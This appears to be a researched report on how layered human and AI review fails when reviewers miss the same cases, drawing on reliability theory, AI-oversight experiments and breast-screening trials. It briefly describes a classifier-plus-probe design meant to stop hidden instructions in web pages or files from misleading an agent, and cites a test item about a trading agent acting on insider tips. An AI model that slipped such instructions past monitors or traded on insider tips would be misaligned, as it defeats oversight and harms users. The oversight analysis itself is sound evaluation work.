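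### Why reviewers who never meet make the same mistakes

Two reviewers can work separately and still miss the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Engineers had hoped to make flight-control software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the outputs to a vote. They hoped the programs would fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware more or less do.

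Eckhardt and Lee imagine a whole population of programmers writing to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of their programs that fail on it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes θ(x) as the "difficulty" of x. If one picks two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other, both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, this gives

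joint failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of the difficulty.

The same formula applies to reviewers if θ(x) is the share of reviewers who miss case x. Suppose half of the dangerous cases are easy and reviewers miss them 1% of the time, while the other half are hard and reviewers miss them 39% of the time. Each reviewer then misses 20% of dangerous cases on average. Two reviewers both miss an easy case 0.01% of the time and a hard case 15.21% of the time, so on average they both miss 7.6% of dangerous cases, not the 4% given by multiplying 20% by 20%. The 3.6-point difference is the variance of θ(x).

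A miss by the first reviewer is a sign that the case is hard. Nearly all the cases the first reviewer missed come from the hard half, so the second reviewer misses 38% of them instead of 20%, even though neither reviewer has influenced the other.

According to Eckhardt and Lee, failures are independent only if practically every input is equally difficult, which they think unlikely in most applications. Even rare failures can be correlated. In one of their invented examples, 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs chosen at random fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, which is nearly 150 times what independence predicts. With majority voting, bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with 5 if failures were independent. Eckhardt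 and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't show how large it usually is.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind also helps less than expected. In the example with easy and hard cases, three reviewers jointly miss 3.0%, but would miss only 0.8% if their errors were independent. Nearly all the remaining cases are then hard, and each additional reviewer misses 39% of them. If 5% of the dangerous cases are unrecognisable to every reviewer, the residual miss rate never falls below 5%, however many reviewers there are.

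A panel that decides by majority can do worse than a single reviewer. If 60% of reviewers miss a particular case, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, and larger majority panels miss it more often. Letting any one of the three stop the case would cut the miss rate to 22% but add false alarms.

This assumes that the reviewers come from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs developed by different methods, and shows that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure. Reviewers of different kinds may also find different cases hard. Suppose a program misses 1% of the cases in one half and 39% in the other, and people do the reverse. Each misses 20% overall, but both miss the same case only about 0.4% of the time, a tenth of the 4% that independence predicts.

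Whether people and programs complement each other in this way depends on the work. The August study found the reverse, with testers doing worse on the commands that the classifier missed. This could differ in real use, where auto mode's typical miss is a mistake about consent, which the user is well placed to catch. Nobody has measured how many of those misses users would stop.

Designers can also give two layers different information. Besides the classifier, auto mode has a probe that scans web pages, files and command output for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them. The classifier receives none of that text, so an instruction that gets past the probe and misleads the agent can't directly influence the classifier. Anthropic argues that getting past both layers is much harder than getting past either one. The design makes this plausible, but checking it requires knowing how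 often attacks that evade the probe also get past the classifier, and Anthropic has not published that rate.

### When nobody has counted the shared misses

Nuclear engineers often have to estimate the chance that two people both fail at a task without any record of joint failures. Many use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst first estimates k, the chance that the second action fails when considered by itself. Then the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, judging by how closely related the two actions are and how soon one follows the other. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the formulas. The last two columns apply them to two reviewers who each miss 20%:

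| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | Second reviewer's miss rate on the first one's misses | Residual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

With high dependence, for example, the second reviewer misses (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2, or 60%, of what the first missed, so together they miss 20% × 60%, or 12%. The reviewers who jointly miss 7.6% because difficulty varies would fall between moderate and high dependence.

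The choice of dependence level matters most when both reviewers are very good. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, assuming independence gives one joint failure in a million cases, while assuming low dependence gives about one in 20,000. Under these formulas, a second check with any dependence can reduce failures by at most a factor of 20, no matter how careful the second checker is.

The factor of 20 is a matter of judgement. Each formula raises the failure rate from k by a fixed share of the gap between k and 1, which is 5% for low dependence, 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Yang and Park say that these values had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

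Yang and Park propose estimating the degree of dependence from counts. If the first reviewer missed w cases and both missed m of them, then

degree of dependence = (m − w × k) ÷ (w × (1 − k)).

For the classifier and the testers, w is 116, m is 110 and k is 86.4%, so the degree of dependence is 9.8 ÷ 15.8, or 62%. This means the testers' catch rate was 62% lower than usual on the commands the classifier had missed. A figure of 62% is somewhat above "high" dependence, but the interval based on the testers' 6 catches runs from about 20% to 80%.

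Yang and Park's data come from students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. No pair had more than two joint failures, and one of the two estimates of 100% rests on a single trial in which a student got both steps wrong. Dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display, which would support giving a second reviewer a different view of the case. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. It also covers consecutive actions by the same student, and the dependence between two separate reviewers may be quite different.

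An organisation that hasn't counted how often both reviewers miss the same case can use the THERP dependence levels to see how much its conclusion relies on the assumption that the reviewers' errors are independent. If the system is acceptable only at zero dependence, the organisation should plant dangerous cases and count how many both reviewers miss before relying on the system.

### Estimating the misses that nobody found

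In the August study, the evaluators knew there were 1,053 dangerous commands because they had planted them. In real traffic, nobody knows the total, and the cases that both reviewers miss leave no record. Capture-recapture estimates the number of these missed cases from the overlap between the two reviewers' catches. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, return them to the lake, and use the share of marked fish in a later catch to estimate what share of the whole population they marked.

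Suppose we had only the catches from the August study. The classifier caught 937 commands and the testers caught 143, of which 137 were the same. The classifier therefore caught 137 of the testers' 143, or 96%. If it caught 96% of all the dangerous commands, the total is

937 × 143 ÷ 137 = 978.

The two reviewers together found 943 different commands, and by capture-recapture we would estimate that about 35 more got past both. The actual number was 110, out of 1,053 commands in total. The estimate would have covered less than a third of the joint misses and put the residual miss rate at 3.6% instead of 10.4%.

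The estimate is too low because it assumes that the testers and the classifier catch commands independently. The commands that testers caught were easier for the classifier than the rest, so its 96% catch rate on them overstates its true rate of 89%. Random error doesn't explain the shortfall, since the usual 95% interval for the estimate, about 950 to 1,010 commands, excludes the true total. An evaluator who saw only that interval would be too confident in the low estimate.

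Capture-recapture underestimates the number of cases both reviewers miss when they tend to miss the same ones, and overestimates it when they complement each other. In the example of a program and people with opposite weaknesses, both would miss about 4 of 1,000 dangerous cases, but the estimate based on their overlap would be about 64. For reviewers of similar kinds, the estimate is best read as a minimum. This applies to the earlier suggestion of having an AI and human reviewers check the same kernel patches, since bugs that are hard for one may well be hard for the other.

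Planted cases can help to correct the estimate. The same calculation in another form is

joint misses = dependence factor × (caught only by the first × caught only by the second) ÷ caught by both.

With a factor of 1, meaning independence, this gives 800 × 6 ÷ 137, or 35. A factor of about 3.1 gives the true 110. An evaluator could measure the factor on planted cases and apply it to real ones, provided the planted cases vary in difficulty about as much as the real ones. Because the testers alone caught only 6 commands, a factor based on this study would be very imprecise. If they had caught 3 more of the commands the classifier missed, the factor would have been about 2.

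### Errors that leave no trace in the file

Some dangerous cases are hard because the evidence is missing, and a more sensitive reviewer doesn't help with those. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps poor households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits if its error rate, measured as overpayments plus underpayments divided by all benefits, is 6% or higher. In the records Chohlas-Wood used, 27 of the 49 jurisdictions (48 states and the District of Columbia) had error rates that high.

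In the simulation, a caseworker decides on a household's benefit, an AI compares the decision with the documents and flags discrepancies, and an experienced reviewer checks each flag before the state pays. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI can detect a wage someone copied wrongly from a pay stub, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those. The share of errors that get corrected is therefore

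share the AI can detect × 80% × 80%.

If the AI can detect half of the errors, this comes to 32%. Perfect detection raises it to 40%, and giving the AI the information to detect every kind of error raises it to 64% without any improvement in its detection rate. (The half is invented, since the real share varies from state to state.)

Chohlas-Wood counted how many of the 27 jurisdictions would get below 6% with the AI's flags alone, and how many would if reviewers also searched the cases without flags in the ordinary way:

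| Assumption about the AI | Flags alone | Flags and ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of detectable errors | 19 | 26 |
| Flags 60% of them | 17 | 25 |
| Flags all of them | 21 | 27 |
| Flags 80%, but can detect fewer kinds | 14 | 25 |
| Flags 80%, and can detect more kinds | 27 | 27 |

Perfect detection brings only two more jurisdictions below the limit when the state relies on flags alone, while detecting more kinds of error brings all of them below it. The wider range of errors includes unreported income, so the AI would need information from outside the application, such as an employer's records. Massachusetts is still above the limit after staff have reviewed every flag, so more staff time makes no difference.

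In the combined approach, a flag on one error can keep reviewers from finding another in the same case, because they check the flagged item and don't search the rest of the file. This is why the District of Columbia narrowly fails in the main simulation, eliminating 55% of its error dollars when it needs to eliminate about 57%. When reviewers also search the rest of each flagged case, all 27 jurisdictions get below the limit, though most have to spend more on review.

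The figures for the combined approach are probably too optimistic. Chohlas-Wood assumes that an ordinary check has a 50% chance of correcting each error in the part of the file it covers, including errors the AI could never detect. But a person who spends ten minutes on the same documents has no more evidence of an undisclosed job than the AI had, unless she phones the household or looks up its wages elsewhere. The simulation also treats each attempt to find or correct an error as independent, so in the simulation an error the AI overlooks is no harder than usual for the next person to catch. No AI read any case files for the study, and Chohlas-Wood says it is still an open question whether AI can find these errors reliably enough.

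## When the second reviewer can see the first verdict

The calculations so far used verdicts that two reviewers reached separately. In practice, the second reviewer often knows what the first decided. A radiologist may open a mammogram that a program has already marked, and a user may get a request to approve a command that the classifier has just blocked.

A reviewer who knows the first verdict may defer to it and give up a correct opinion, or put in less effort because the case has already been checked once. She may also overcorrect, rejecting sound verdicts because she doesn't want to approve them automatically. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives invented examples of deference and reduced effort. One radiologist notices faint spikes at the edge of a lump but reports it as probably benign because a program gave it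 a low score. Another, in a busy session, signs off a mammogram without looking closely because the program marked nothing, and misses a small tumour.

A second reviewer who defers to the first verdict, or puts in less effort because of it, repeats the first reviewer's mistakes, while one who overcorrects adds mistakes where the first was right. An evaluator can see which effect is larger by measuring the second reviewer's accuracy separately on the cases the first got right and the cases the first got wrong.

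### People and AI models on 3,957 items

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made this measurement in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 people recruited online, who gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Other items tested factual knowledge or reasoning. Three people answered each item without help, three with one form of AI help, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

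The results for unaided people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were as follows, with some cells filled in by subtraction:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because a person could correct the AI on those items. The 15.5% is the risk, because on those items a person would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would score 78.0% (65.3% + 12.7%).

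Their third measure is people's accuracy on the items the AI got wrong, which was 36.7% without help. This measure matters most for a second review because the residual miss rate depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses the second reviewer catches.

The two AI models' mistakes were also more similar to each other than to people's. On the 3,163 held-out test items, the correlation between mistakes was 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.41 for people and each model. People were slightly less accurate than either model on these items, but they would still have been more useful than Gemini as a second reviewer for Sonnet.

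### People's answers with AI help

One form of help showed people up to three answers from Sonnet, with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence, so people did not see which one it ranked highest.

| People's accuracy | Without help | With suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items the AI got right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
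| Items the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

With help, people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. An evaluator who looked only at the first row, which barely changed, would miss this. The share of items that both got wrong rose from 22.0% to 27.6%, and the score from perfect selection fell from 78.0% to about 72%. By the formula given earlier, the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6, so people with help were roughly as poor a check on Sonnet as Gemini was.

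The other form of help split each question into smaller ones, and Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

The effect on dangerous cases is clearest in the robot tasks. Without help, people judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly. That share fell to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with the split questions, so the miss rate rose from about 10% to 19% and 15%, respectively. People with help also stopped fewer safe plans. In both conditions, accuracy rose where the AI was right, so deference outweighed any overcorrection.

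People still deferred to Sonnet when its preference was hidden. In one item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager, so the reference verdict was "not deceptive". All three unaided people agreed. All three people who saw suggested answers, which included arguments for both sides, chose "deceptive", though with less confidence than the unaided group. On the deception items, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. This may be because Sonnet argued better for the answer it preferred.

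These differences do not prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues treat the comparison as observational because they ran the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026 and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. On two of the eight datasets, the model that gave the help could not search the web, although the version they scored could. Accuracy with suggested answers fell by 26 points on one of those datasets, and some of that fall may reflect bad advice as much as undue trust. The difference in web access can't explain the result on the robot tasks.

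Shi and colleagues also chose items that were hard for AI, using only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because people can't correct a model that makes no mistakes. Where an AI is right 95% of the time, people could correct at most 5% of its verdicts, so the 12.7% is not an estimate of what a human check would add elsewhere. Newer models may leave people less to correct on these items too.

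### Law students reviewing debt cases

AI help worked much better in a court task. If someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which usually gives the creditor what it asked for. Staff must first check that the papers meet the legal requirements, and at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County they have about four minutes per case.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 law students to review default judgment cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict and an explanation, with quotes linked to the highlighted passage in the original file. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6.0%, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

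Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply the following counts, in which each of 204 case reviews covers seven requirements:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| False alarms, approximately | 144 | 77 |

The miss rate fell from about 25% to 16%, but six of the eight additional catches involved one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than it did in its original complaint. Students with the assistant caught one fewer defect on the requirement for the debtor's address. The time limit may also have affected the comparison. After ten minutes, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which would turn some defects into misses, probably more often for the slower group.

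The students with the assistant followed some of its wrong verdicts on requirements that unaided students judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues report that the assisted students still caught most of the assistant's mistakes and were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements.

### Nurses and a misleading forecast

For *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods ran an experiment that deliberately included cases in which the AI was wrong. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses remotely monitored simulated patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition,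 they also saw the AI's forecast of the percentage chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

Accurate forecasts improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. These percentages describe changes in how well the ratings of concern matched the patients' condition. They aren't error rates, so they aren't comparable to the miss rates from the other studies.

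The notes had very little influence. Participants followed the forecast, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the notes did not support it. In this experiment, showing people the evidence was not enough to make them question a prominent verdict.

### Why help worked in one study and not another

The accuracy of the AI explains much of the difference. The effect of help on overall accuracy is

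change = AI's accuracy × change where the AI is right + AI's error rate × change where the AI is wrong.

With suggested answers, people's accuracy rose 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and fell 16.1 points where it was wrong. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, so the net effect was 65.3% × 7.3 − 34.7% × 16.1, or −0.8 points. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate model, the suggestions would break even at a model accuracy of 69%. At 93%, the court assistant's average accuracy over the seven requirements, they would add 5.7 points, close to the 5.3 that the law students gained. That match is partly luck, because the tasks and people were different. But the calculation shows that the same readiness to follow advice can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how good the adviser is.

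A rise in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the second review is working. In the example with 93% accuracy, people would correct only 20.6% of the AI's mistakes instead of 36.7%. If those mistakes include the dangerous cases, the second review is a worse safeguard even though overall accuracy has risen.

The court task was also easier to check. A student who doubts the date of a last payment can click on the quote and read it in seconds instead of searching about 55 pages. The largest time savings came on requirements that involved this kind of search. By contrast, no single passage settles whether a message is deceptive. The students also had 80 minutes of training and an explicit list of requirements, so they knew what a correct verdict depended on.

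The nursing experiment suggests that evidence helps less when a striking verdict appears beside it. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. An organisation could build a court assistant that shows the quotes and leaves the student to decide, then compare it with one that also shows a verdict, on cases where the AI is wrong.

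### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals had the same problem long before AI. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the dose herself and then compares results, and primed if the first nurse shares information that may influence her, such as by saying "this is 5 milligrams, can you check it?"

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared it with the patient's records to find errors. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

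| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Judged only by whether checks were completed, hospital compliance with double-checking was over 93%. Yet among these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

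When the rules let nurses choose whether to double-check a dose, they did so for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided that a dose needs it. Since nobody assigned the checks at random, nurses may also choose to check in circumstances where errors are less likely anyway.

The study is good evidence that a mandatory second check can become a formality. It provides almost no evidence of how well independent checks work, because 36 doses are far too few to measure an error rate.

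### Recording a verdict first

The simplest remedy is to have the second reviewer commit to a verdict before seeing the first. Conti and colleagues describe how radiologists in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography screening, read each examination without the program's marks and then with them. The trial compared the whole arrangement with ordinary screening, so its results can't show how much this step contributed. Shi and colleagues suggest the same remedy for AI oversight but did not test it.

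If the second reviewer may change her answer after seeing the first verdict, the organisation should keep her answers from before and after she sees it. It can then count how often seeing the verdict led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to abandon a correct answer.

This remedy gives up most of the time that AI help saves. The law students were faster because they did not have to search the files themselves, which they would have to do if they judged each requirement before seeing the assistant's answer. An organisation that can't do this for every case can do it for a random sample, which is enough to measure deference but won't prevent it in the remaining cases.

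### Hiding the first verdict

A reviewer who never sees the first verdict can't defer to it. European guidelines for breast screening recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's decision.

The evidence that this finds more cancers is weaker than one might expect. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2024), a study of past screening records, found that less experienced radiologists relied on more experienced partners whose opinions they could see. The researchers found no harm to the service's results and thought that newly qualified readers might benefit, but warned that the loss of independence might lower cancer detection. Both effects are possible because deferring to a better reader prevents some mistakes but leaves that reader's own mistakes uncorrected.

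To hide the first verdict, an organisation must also hide anything that reveals it. In the experiment with suggested answers, people could not see the model's ranking but still tended to choose the answer it ranked highest. A queue that contains only flagged cases also reveals the first verdict. An organisation can mix in some passed cases so that the second reviewer can't assume every case is suspicious. Reviewing the added cases takes time, but some of them will be ones the first reviewer should have flagged.

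Hiding the verdict doesn't remove all dependence. Two reviewers may still find the same cases hard, as the 0.41 correlation between unaided people and AI models shows.

### Sending disagreements to a third reviewer

When two reviewers judge separately and disagree, breast screening programmes often have a third radiologist or a panel decide, a step called arbitration. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms*, the first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and the two readers together about 6%. After arbitration, the centres recalled fewer women than the first reader would have, and found more cancers.

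Arbitration can therefore reduce both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. The comparison with a single reader is imperfect because these first readers knew a colleague would look at the same images, and they might have read differently on their own.

A third reviewer can only help where the first two disagree, so there are fewer chances to help when the second reviewer defers to the first. In the study of 3,957 items, exactly one of Sonnet and the unaided people was right on 28.2% of items (12.7% + 15.5%). A third reviewer who picks one of the two answers would have to choose correctly on more than 55% of those items to beat Sonnet's accuracy of 65.3%. If the third reviewer chose correctly on 75% of them, the final accuracy would be 71%. With people who had seen the suggested answers, the same third reviewer would have only about 18% of items to settle, and the final accuracy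 would be 68%.

Choosing between a person and an AI by their confidence worked poorly. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of help. Even with the best selection rule picked after the fact for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate. One reason is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time and so appear certain. On the unsafe robot tasks, one selection rule passed over 39 correct human verdicts because Sonnet's wrong answers were unanimous.

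A human arbitrator may also trust one side too readily if she knows which verdict came from a machine. The Health Research Authority's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS)* describes a British study of this problem, where expert panels re-read mammograms from about 10,000 women with an AI as the second reader. Until such results are available, an organisation can hide from the arbitrator who gave each verdict.

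### A legal rule for two separate checks

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second human check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. It applies from 2 December 2027, because a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for this class of system.

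Both people have to confirm a match, so the rule protects against false matches and may cause an organisation to reject some true ones. But if the second person always agrees with the first, the second check adds nothing.

The word "separately" suggests that each person should reach their own conclusion, but the article does not say that the second must not know what the first decided. Both also start from the match the software proposed, so they can share its mistake even if they never speak to each other. An organisation could reduce these risks by showing each person several similar faces without marking the one the software chose, and by recording each answer before either person sees the other's. It could also include known false matches among the real ones and count how many both people confirm.

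## Testing the whole review chain in use

A hospital may know how often its radiologists and its software each miss a cancer, and how often both miss the same one, and still not know how many cancers its screening programme will miss. Radiologists may read scans differently once software sorts their work. Some cases never reach a reviewer, and a correct flag doesn't help if nobody acts on it. An evaluator has to test the whole chain, from the incoming case to the final action, to measure these effects.

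*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for doctors, describes a randomised trial in which a chain of doctor and language model did much worse than the model alone. The trial tested diagnostic reasoning on written cases. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, while doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it. The difference between the doctors' two scores could easily be due to chance.

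A component's measured accuracy may not hold in a new setting either. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies of programs reading mammograms on their own. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.89, but they estimate that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. They advise every screening programme to test the software locally before using it.

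Breast screening is the best-tested case, because researchers have compared whole chains on hundreds of thousands of women.

### A randomised trial of two screening chains

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the main detection results of MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two chains. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

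The radiologists first read without the program's marks, but they could see its score from the start. They had instructions to recall women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, they could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

After 19 exclusions, 105,915 women remained. The table gives the results for both chains, with the interval cancers and false alarms calculated from the published figures:

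| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported chain found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found by two radiologists (confidence interval 9% to 51%). The false-alarm rates were practically the same, and radiologists in the AI-supported chain did 44% less reading.

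Because of random assignment, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so the difference comes from the chains or from chance. Hernström and colleagues also kept women in their assigned group when something went wrong. The software failed on 342 examinations in the AI group, and these went through ordinary reading but still counted as AI-supported. A test of the program alone would probably leave such cases out, but a hospital that buys the program will have them too.

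The trial can't separate the contributions of the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading for, which may have affected how carefully they read. Only 16 radiologists took part, most with long experience, and all the images came from one make of X-ray machine.

### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

The detection rate counts only the cancers that screening finds. To estimate how many it misses, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which come to light after a screening has not found them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

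MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%, so the AI-supported chain would pass only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the chain narrowly passed. This is good evidence that the AI-supported chain doesn't miss many more cancers, but it does not establish that the chain misses fewer.

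The width of that interval depends almost entirely on the number of interval cancers. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15, so the upper limit is

0.88 × e^(1.96 × 0.15) = 1.18.

If each group had had 88 interval cancers, the upper limit would have been 1.34, and the chain would have failed the test even though the groups did equally well. More than 100,000 women were barely enough to rule out a 20% rise in misses. Any organisation whose dangerous cases are this rare will need a similarly large trial to rule out a rise of that size.

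Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of misses. The count includes tumours that were not yet visible at screening, and it leaves out missed tumours that grow so slowly that they are found only at the next screening.

### Overdiagnosis

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance aside, the other 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she does not need. In this report's terms, it is a false alarm counted as a catch in the reference verdict, because a pathologist can confirm that tissue is cancerous but not whether it would have caused harm if left alone.

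Overdiagnosis occurs in ordinary screening too. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) cite a British review that put the rate at 11% to 19%, depending on the method. They think the extra cancers found in MASAI suggest a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Small size is weak evidence, however, since early detection and overdiagnosis would both produce small tumours. The types of tumour are more informative. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. Of these, 12 were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is the greatest worry. The group also had 53 more invasive cancers, but only 21 more of subtypes other than luminal A, which is generally the least aggressive. Some of the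 extra cancers were therefore probably worth finding, but how many is unknown. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Overdiagnosis can also make a reviewer's catch rate look better than it is. Gommers and colleagues report catch rates of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 65 unexplained cancers were harmless. Without them, the AI-supported chain would have found 273 of 355, or 76.9%. It would still have done no worse than two radiologists, but its lead would have fallen from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1.

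Later screening rounds could help settle the question. If the AI-supported chain found cancers early, the next round should find fewer in the AI group.

### Letting both chains read the same mammograms

A study can be much smaller if every woman goes through both chains. ScreenTrustCAD used this design to compare one radiologist plus an AI program with two radiologists. The program judged the same examinations as the radiologists, who did not see its results, and it could send a case to the joint discussion by itself. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that the two radiologists and the program together found more cancers than the two radiologists alone.

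That result was almost certain in advance, because an extra reader who can only add cases to the discussion takes no catches away. The size of the gain and the number of added false alarms matter more. Lehnen and colleagues measured both in a similar study of 15,356 women in Germany:

| Readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 105 | 689 |
| One radiologist plus AI | about 111 | 704 |
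| Two radiologists plus AI | 115 | 838 |

Two radiologists and the program together found 10 more cancers than two radiologists alone, but also recalled 139 more women who did not have cancer. One radiologist and the program found about 6 more cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance.

All nine invasive cancers that only the program found resembled the luminal A type, which is less aggressive. The 13 that the program missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. A hospital that replaced a radiologist with the program might find more cancers in total but miss more of the aggressive ones.

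The study's catch rates are relative because the researchers counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers had found. The three together therefore scored 100%. Counting interval cancers would lower the rate for every combination of readers.

The researchers in this study used double readings to calculate how one radiologist and a program would perform together, but no radiologist in the study worked that way. A radiologist without a colleague might take more care, or might trust the program too much. The radiologists in MASAI worked in the chain being tested, so its results include the effects of any such change.

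### Letting radiologists choose

PRAIM, a German study, screened 463,094 women, over four times as many as MASAI, but without random assignment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe how 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. The results depend heavily on a statistical adjustment:

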